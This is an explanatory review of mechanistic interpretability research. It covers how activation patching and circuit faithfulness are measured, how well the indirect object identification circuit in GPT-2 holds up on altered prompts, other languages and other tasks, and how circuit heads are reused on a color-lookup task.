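# How far interpretability findings from one task generalize to other behavior

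## How a component is tied to a task, and what generalizing would mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of what they know about the insides of language models comes from narrow tasks. A researcher picks a task that the model does reliably and that has a clear right answer, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", writes hundreds of prompts of the same form, and looks for the parts of the network that the answer depends on. A narrow task keeps the experiment controlled, but it doesn't show whether those parts do the same job on a reworded prompt, on another task, or in ordinary text, where there is usually no single right next word.

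In *Zoom In*, an essay about image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and labeled the claim speculative. If they are right, explaining a feature or circuit once would help explain other models and tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, described the worst case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and finding a circuit for each task leaves researchers no better off than having the full model. They argued against this view because their own evidence suggested that a fairly small number of general building blocks might serve many tasks.

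### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running state of these vectors the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier layers have added. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

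Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head working at the word "in" can pick up information from "Colosseum" and add it to the vector at "in". The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can disable one without disabling the others. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. A block contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs one number.

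A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on. It can be a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that a separate network has learned to pick out. The choice among these matters a good deal, partly because models have far more neurons than heads and MLP blocks. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

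### Patching and ablation on one prompt

The activation of a component is whatever it outputs on a given prompt. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the Colosseum prompt:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".
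2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single MLP block, with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the model now leans toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt mentions.
5. Repeat for the other components.

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the technique to non-experts, using the Eiffel Tower in place of the Louvre. It adds that a research experiment sweeps over layers, positions and pairs of prompts rather than relying on a single patch.

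The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt keeps the language and the type of question constant, so patching from it identifies components that process the landmark, but not those that only register an English sentence about a location. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would identify components that track language. A pair of prompts about the same landmark, one asking for its city and the other for its country, would identify components that select which attribute to recall. The question of which components matter for a single prompt therefore has several correct answers.

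Researchers usually measure the effect as a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". The subtraction cancels out contributions that raise the logit of every city name equally. The measure also suits the residual stream, which is additive, because each component's contribution raises or lowers the difference by some amount. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, but they caution that a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

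Patching can run in two directions. Take the Colosseum prompt as the clean one and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, in which case "Rome" disappears. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, in which case "Rome" comes back. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, although each is sufficient. If the answer needs both heads, restoring one changes nothing, although each is necessary. The first situation occurs in real models, where some heads contribute little to a task until another head fails, then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the original head look much less important than it is.

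Ablation is similar to patching but cruder. It replaces a component's output with zeros, with its average over a set of prompts, or with its value on another input, and the researcher records what the model loses. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zeros can push the model into states far from its normal operation. Averages and values from other inputs disrupt the model less, and usefully remove only the information that varies across the prompts. If all the prompts ask about landmarks, for example, the ablated model still has the information that the answer should be a place.

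Heimersheim and Nanda write that activation patching "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions" of prompts. A claim about behavior on other prompts requires an experiment that includes them.

### From components to circuits

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Finding one by patching every connection is slow. Even GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that researchers in this area study most, has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Many researchers therefore estimate all the patching effects at once from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes inside the network, and keep the few percent of connections with the largest estimates.

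The check on a proposed circuit is to leave it alone, ablate everything else, and see how much of the behavior survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, write the result as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the metric, usually the logit difference. The full model is the untouched one, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means that it reaches the same logit difference as the full model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the connections and a score of at least 0.85.

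Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some components push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can do better on the metric than the full model. A researcher who has found only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may therefore think the circuit is complete. A score below 0 means that the circuit pushes the model further from the right answer than ablating everything would. Scores are also unreliable when the denominator is small. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) warn in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that when the full and ablated models differ only slightly, trivial changes in the logits produce extreme scores. Because of the harmful components, Mueller and colleagues report two numbers, one that rewards circuits that perform well and one that penalizes scores above or below 1.

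### Comparing the circuits of two tasks

The easiest way to compare two circuits is to measure their overlap. Researchers usually use the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no parts.

A transfer test is more demanding. The researcher takes the circuit found on one task, runs it on another task's prompts with the rest of the model ablated, and computes its faithfulness there. Kisako and colleagues specify that only the list of connections to leave intact carries over, while both the clean and corrupted activations come from the second task's prompts. So the test measures whether the same connections are enough for the new task.

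Overlap and faithfulness can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model can complete "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", and that a researcher finds a circuit of ten components for each task. Nine components are the same in both circuits, and they identify the country and carry that information to the end of the sentence. The tenth is an MLP block that supplies capitals in one circuit and a different MLP block that supplies currencies in the other. The circuits therefore share 9 of 11 distinct components, an overlap of 0.82. The researcher then tests both circuits on the currency prompts, using France as the corrupted country and "yen" minus "euro" as the logit difference. The full model scores 4.0. When every activation is replaced with its value on the French prompt, the model answers "euro" and scores −4.0. The currency circuit alone scores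 3.2, so its faithfulness is (3.2 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.90. The capital circuit alone scores −3.2, so its faithfulness is 0.8 / 8.0 = 0.10. Despite the high overlap, the capital circuit is nearly useless for currencies because it lacks the MLP block that supplies them.

Real circuits can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Hanna and colleagues compared a task of naming the country for a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") with one of naming the category for a thing ("diamonds, and other"). The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the categories task. Overlap is symmetrical, so it cannot capture that difference, which probably arose because the category circuit was much larger. Overlap and transfer correlated strongly (0.86) across all their pairs of tasks,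 but circuits with almost nothing in common would be expected to fail on each other's tasks. Overlap predicted little in the middle range, where the interesting cases lie.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank studied circuits for operations on strings of symbols in *Circuit Compositions* (2024). The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most pairs (0.36 to 0.42, against a usual 0.20 to 0.30), yet they did worse on each other's tasks than other circuits did. Kisako and colleagues sometimes saw the opposite, with more transfer than the overlap would suggest, and they think a few high-impact connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

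Their main result, from transfer tests on carefully chosen tasks, is that a circuit depended more on what the task required than on the symbols in the input. In five models, the circuit for arithmetic in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3 =") resembled the circuit for the same arithmetic in words ("two times one plus three equals"), both in its components and in which tasks it could handle. When the model only had to spell out the expression, without calculating it, the same input produced a different circuit. Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on grammar tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

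High transfer could also occur because the model needs those components for every task. To check specificity, Li and Subramani ablated the circuit for one task and recorded how far accuracy on that task fell, then ablated the circuits of five other tasks and recorded the average fall on the same task. The difference between the two falls, called the specificity gap, was 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with one method and 5.4 for those found with another. Ablating a different task's circuit therefore did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

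Circuits built from neurons had gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, so they were far more specific. They were also unstable, since neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. The same model's parts can therefore look general or specialized, depending on how finely the researcher divides it. Finding that two tasks share most of their heads is weak evidence for a shared algorithm unless unrelated tasks share clearly fewer.

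### What can happen when the task changes

When a researcher has tied a component to one task and moves to another, the best outcome is that the component plays the same role in both. For example, an attention head that copies a name from earlier in the prompt in the first task might copy a price in the second. To show this, the researcher has to check what the head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream, as well as whether ablating it hurts both tasks.

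The same component may play different roles in different tasks. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found nothing that all three have in common. A circuit for recognizing cats and a circuit for recognizing cars could both include that neuron, and an overlap count would record it as shared. This can happen even more easily with whole heads and MLP blocks, since two tasks can use unrelated features inside the same one.

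Alternatively, different components may carry out the same computation. Overlap is then low and the transfer test fails, even though one description of the algorithm would hold for both tasks. The backup heads show that models contain such duplicates. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found change from one example of a task to the next. This variation may be due to duplicates too, or to noise from the method used to find the circuits, and the overlap figures can't distinguish between the two.

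Finally, a component can account for only part of the behavior on a new task. It does the same job as before, but the new task also requires other computation, so faithfulness is intermediate. Word problems are a plausible example, since they require both arithmetic and reading. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for word problems fell between those for calculating and those for converting expressions into words, but their models solved only 11% to 37% of the word problems, which makes the circuits hard to interpret. A partial result can also mean that the original task showed only part of what the component does.

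Before choosing among these readings, a researcher has to rule out the measuring method as an explanation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same six choices, and seemingly minor changes often produced very different faithfulness scores for the same circuit. The method used to find circuits matters as much. When Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A researcher who compares a published circuit for one task with a circuit found by another method for a second task could therefore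 mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

A circuit's size can also make it seem more general than it is. Kisako and colleagues at first gave every circuit 2.5% of the model's connections, and the circuit for spelling out expressions seemed able to do arithmetic. This apparent ability shrank when they cut each circuit to the smallest size that could still do its own task. The spelling circuit had probably included connections it didn't need.

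### Changes of prompt, task, language and model

The meaning of "generalizes" also depends on what changes. The smallest change is to the prompt, which might use other names, another word order or a longer sentence while the rule for the right answer stays the same. A failure here counts most against the original explanation, which was supposed to cover these cases. A change of task changes the rule itself, and a failure there may show only that the researcher found a specialized mechanism and described it correctly. A change of language or modality keeps the question but changes the form of the input, as when a model answers in Italian or names a landmark from a photograph instead of a sentence. These categories can overlap, since arithmetic in number words could count as a new prompt or a new format.

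The model stays fixed through all these changes, so "the same head" has a clear meaning. Across different models, the phrase has no meaning until someone specifies which parts of the two networks correspond. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a way to learn such a correspondence, for example from a one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a three-billion-parameter one. The transferred circuits usually came close to those found directly in the larger model. A correspondence learned on one task sometimes worked for others, but how well it worked depended on the tasks.

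Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which claims about one model should hold for another, and proposes five ways two mechanisms might correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. The list omits a head's number within its layer. That number is arbitrary, as Trott explains in a blog post on the paper, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, so a claim about head 2 of layer 4 cannot carry over even to a copy of the model retrained from a different random start. Trott tested the scheme on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about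 two billion tokens of training text, but their positions varied considerably. The test covered only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, though Trott regards function as the one respect in which two mechanisms must agree to count as the same.

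## The indirect object circuit on changed prompts

The most closely studied circuit is the one for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

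### How the circuit completes a sentence

Wang and colleagues concluded that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm does not depend on the wording, the place, the object or the order of the names, so in principle it should work for any sentence in which one name appears twice and the other once.

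The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. A head selects where to attend by comparing a vector at its own position, the query, with a vector at each position so far, the key. In the example sentence, the heads work in this order:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
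2. Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) supply similar information by another route. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already copied "John" from its first mention onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", an induction head matches this copy and attends to "went", so its output also indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John". They add the information about the repeat to the queries of the name mover heads, which lowers those heads' attention to "John".
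4. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also work at "to". With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Of the other ten heads, eight are backups for the name movers and two are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The evidence for these roles goes beyond attention patterns. To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of name tokens through each head's weights. For name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry information about both which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and when the researchers separated the two, position had the larger effect. Changing only the position information in the outputs of the duplicate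 token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts that had the same templates but three different names. Such prompts contain no repeated name, so the averages carry no information about which name is the repeat. They left the MLP blocks alone. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%. (They compared the two logit differences directly and did not subtract the score of an empty circuit.)

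The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their behavior. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, most of the original logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently has ways of reaching the answer that the circuit leaves out.

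### Trouble on the original templates

A circuit has to describe the model on its original task before we can ask how far it generalizes, and for the indirect object circuit, the results depend heavily on how this is tested. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the templates and varied only the measurement. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness rose to well over 100%. This is awkward because that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages also lowered the scores, but the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated.

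Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. The per-prompt scores also varied widely. The middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. So although the average was near 87%, the circuit did much better or much worse than the model on many prompts.

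Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights came from a hand-written program, so they knew the correct circuit in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Setting that connection to zero destroys information the program needs, while replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit under the first method but not the second. Similarly, for IOI, replacing activations with their averages tests only the choice between names, while setting them to zero also tests whether the circuit can predict that a name should come next.

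An average can also hide the kinds of prompt on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases. They ran the IOI circuit on 1,000 prompts, each time filling in the rest of the model with activations from one of 1,000 other prompts, for a million pairs. They compared the circuit's next-word probabilities with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. On "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the prompt that supplied the other activations.

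This was a harsh test, since the two prompts could differ in place and object as well as in names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the algorithm uses neither the place nor the object. When they matched both, as in the original work, the average fell to 0.59 and 99% of pairs scored below 2.49, but the worst case was still 8.83. They list the ten worst matched pairs, and in all of them the model correctly gives the indirect object while the circuit gives the subject. For example, when Brandon and Rachel have fun at a store and Rachel gives someone a basketball, the model answers "Brandon" and the circuit answers "Rachel".

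Seven of those ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, although the prompts drew equally on eight objects. The circuit also did especially badly on these two objects in the test with unmatched prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not trace any. The data includes only eight objects, so others may well produce larger errors. The method does not always produce large errors, however. A circuit for choosing a later year, in sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", had a worst case of only 0.60 under the same matched conditions.

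A circuit can also differ from the model by answering correctly where the model errs. GPT-2 small wrongly picks the subject on just under 1% of IOI prompts, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. With averages as the replacement values, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the other errors it gave the correct name, since only two answers were allowed. They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same size did less well. Heads outside the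 published circuit therefore help decide the answer on these prompts, but omitting them barely changes an average over all prompts because the errors are rare.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They required that a circuit be as likely to outperform the full model on a given prompt as the full model is to outperform it, that the rest of the model retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and that the circuit contain no superfluous connections. The IOI circuit failed all three tests on its own task, while two circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand passed all three. Shi and colleagues add that the circuits found in trained models, including IOI, are still far from random selections of components. The IOI circuit is best thought of as a good approximation to the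 model's average behavior on these templates, and its performance on new templates should be judged by that standard.

### Repeating both names

The algorithm removes every name that appears more than once, so it has nothing left to output when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues used this to predict a weakness in the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of the subject (here, John), so that both names appeared twice. The model's logit difference fell to 1.23, and it preferred the subject on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The prediction succeeded only in part, because the model still preferred the right name on 77% of the prompts that the algorithm cannot solve. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition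 heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but left the mechanism to later work.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up the question two years later and ran the circuit itself on such prompts. They compared three formats, with 200 prompts each:

- **Base IOI** is the original format.
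- **DoubleIO** adds a remark about the indirect object after the opening clause, such as "Mary was happy", so that each name appears twice.
- **TripleIO** adds a second remark, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

TripleIO should be even harder than DoubleIO. If the circuit suppresses the name that occurs most often, it should now suppress "Mary" and output "John".

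| Prompts | Original circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The circuit solved both new formats almost perfectly, although its algorithm implies that it should fail. The full model did progressively worse on them. Because the aim is to explain the model, the circuit's accuracy alone does not show that it generalizes well. On TripleIO, the circuit's preference for the right name is more than two and a half times the model's.

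Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test itself. They call the effect "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. It works as follows:

1. In the original prompts only the subject appears twice. The circuit therefore includes the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John", where they matter, and not at other words.
2. In a DoubleIO prompt, the same heads in the full model also respond to the second "Mary", since she is now a repeat too.
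3. To test the circuit, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages. The response to the second "Mary" lies outside it and disappears, while the response to the second "John" remains.
4. The S-inhibition heads now receive information about only one repeated name, and they lower the name movers' attention to "John".
5. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

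The circuit gets the information about which name to exclude from the experimenter's choice of which positions to leave intact. This choice was harmless on the original prompts because the subject was the only repeated name, so nobody had reason to notice it before testing the new prompts.

Attention measurements support this account. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6 each divide their attention about equally between the repeats of the two names. In the isolated circuit, all four favor the subject, head 8.6 by more than two to one. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favor the subject even in the full model. This may be why the model still does fairly well on DoubleIO, where its average logit difference corresponds to an 89% preference for "Mary" over "John".

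### Whether the circuit generalized

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on them. They started from the published circuit and restored some of the paths that the test had cut. For DoubleIO, the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads brought the circuit closest to the model. Adding these ten connections lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, for a faithfulness of 0.765. For TripleIO, they added another ten from the third "Mary" and reached a faithfulness of 0.778. The original, DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits all have the same 26 heads. The original 110 connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's 120 and 85% of the TripleIO circuit's 130.

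Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". There is good support for this as a claim about the heads' roles. They measured the effect of every head in the model and found no additional name movers. The original S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The duplicate token heads do the same thing at the second "Mary" as at the second "John", which now works against the correct answer. This also explains why the model gets worse as "Mary" recurs, as one would expect from the heads' roles.

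The case is weaker than the overlap figures suggest. Wang and colleagues defined a node of the circuit as a head at a particular position in the sentence. By that definition, the duplicate token heads at the second "Mary" are new nodes, so the overlap is 100% only if position is ignored. High overlap was also likely from the start, because the search began with the old circuit and added to it.

A task can have more than one working circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search procedure to avoid connections it had already used, and found two subnetworks of GPT-2 that each chose the right name on every IOI prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both subnetworks are much larger than the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and they may well pass through many of the same heads. Choosing the right name is also an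 easier standard than matching the model's logits. Still, the result shows that finding the same connections on new prompts does not rule out other sets that would work equally well.

The more serious gap is that the algorithm can't explain the model's answer. In the revised circuit, the S-inhibition heads receive information about both repeated names, so removing repeated names can't determine the answer, and something else has to favor one of them. Nainani and colleagues found part of an explanation in the order of the names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when the indirect object came first, and previous token head 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first. They left a full account of the choice to future work. On the evidence so far, the heads kept their functions on the new prompts, but the published circuit stopped matching the model and the three-step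 algorithm no longer described the model's computation.

### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

The order of the names matters on ordinary IOI prompts too. Researchers call the two orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B the subject. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and the same sentence beginning "John and Mary" is BABA. Miller and colleagues had already found that the circuit's faithfulness was consistently higher on BABA prompts. If researchers find a circuit by averaging over both orders, they cannot tell from it whether the model handles the two differently.

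Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided the averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward. Whenever a head attends strongly to a word, the method removes contributions from earlier components until that attention falls below a threshold, and records what it removed. Each recorded contribution is a signal, which is information that one component writes in a particular direction of the residual stream and a later head uses to select where to attend. The procedure needs only one run of the model, with no second prompt, so it avoids the average activations that give away the answer in S2 hacking. It explains where heads attend but does not trace what causes an MLP block to write a given signal.

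Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For each model, they kept the prompts it answered correctly, measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, and grouped the similar ones. The circuits of GPT-2 small fell into two clear clusters, one for each name order (ABBA and BABA), and wording made little difference within them. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, grouped by wording instead, with no consistent split by name order. Those of Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, followed neither pattern cleanly. So rewording that changes a circuit in one model may leave it almost unchanged in another, and a test of generalization that varies only the wording could miss the main division in GPT-2 small.

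The groups were generally more distinct when Franco and colleagues compared signals than when they compared only components. Name mover head 9.9 shows why, since it has the same job in both of GPT-2's clusters but very different signals direct its attention in each. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that an automatic labeling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to". Because the two signals match, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

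That route isn't available in an ABBA prompt, where the right answer is the first of the two names. For "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", head 9.9 instead received signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". The difference is consistent with the earlier finding that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself. If the subject came first, avoiding its position means choosing the second name. On this reading, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues describes the result the two mechanisms share, but not how each one produces it.

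It is less clear how reliable the labels are. A language model wrote them after seeing examples of text in which a signal was strong, and a language model also judged whether they fitted. By a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that distinguished strong examples from random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. But the claim that head 9.9 receives different signals doesn't depend on the labels, because it comes from comparing the signals' directions.

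Induction head 5.9 in GPT-2 changed less, receiving nearly identical signals in typical ABBA and BABA circuits. The signals that reached head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely resembled those that reached head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, which suggests that different heads can play similar roles. Someone comparing only which heads appear in each circuit would count 5.9 and 9.9 equally as shared and miss the resemblance between 3.2 and 4.7.

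Translating the task gave a similar result. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, while those in Gemma-2 2B grouped only by language.

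Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and a standard measure of syntactic distance was 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B, and the correlations with distance in language ancestry were 0.88 and 0.84. These correlations come from only six pairs of languages, drawn from four languages of which three are Romance, and Franco and colleagues describe this result, too, as suggestive.

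## The indirect object circuit on other tasks

Changing the names in IOI prompts, adding extra repeats or translating the prompts doesn't change the rule for the right answer. Studying a different task tests the stronger claim that the heads in the IOI circuit do jobs general enough to be useful elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues made the first strong case for this claim by tracing the circuit for a task with no obvious linguistic connection to IOI and comparing the two circuits head by head.

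### From names to colors

In the other task, Colored Objects, each prompt contains a list of three objects and a question about the color of one. For example, the list might be "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and the question "What color is the pencil?", so the model should answer "Blue". Every prompt begins with one solved example, which is enough to make the model answer with a color. The sentences are very different from those in IOI, but in both tasks the model has to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it, and a repeated word (here "pencil") helps to identify the right item.

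GPT-2 small did poorly on Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, and first had to find the IOI circuit again in the larger model. All the types of head reappeared, but the negative name mover had a different effect. Negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, while the one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which favors the right answer. Head 19.1 affected the logit difference more than any other head did.

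They found both circuits by path patching, a form of activation patching in which the copied activation can reach only one chosen destination, such as the final logits or the queries of a particular head. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model. They did not patch the MLP blocks, so the comparison covers attention heads only.

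| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads, at the second "John" | Mostly the same heads, at the second "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads lower their attention to "John" | Content gatherer heads raise their attention to "blue" |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |

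When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each step, the two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78%). Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two circuits of these sizes drawn at random from 384 heads would share about two heads.

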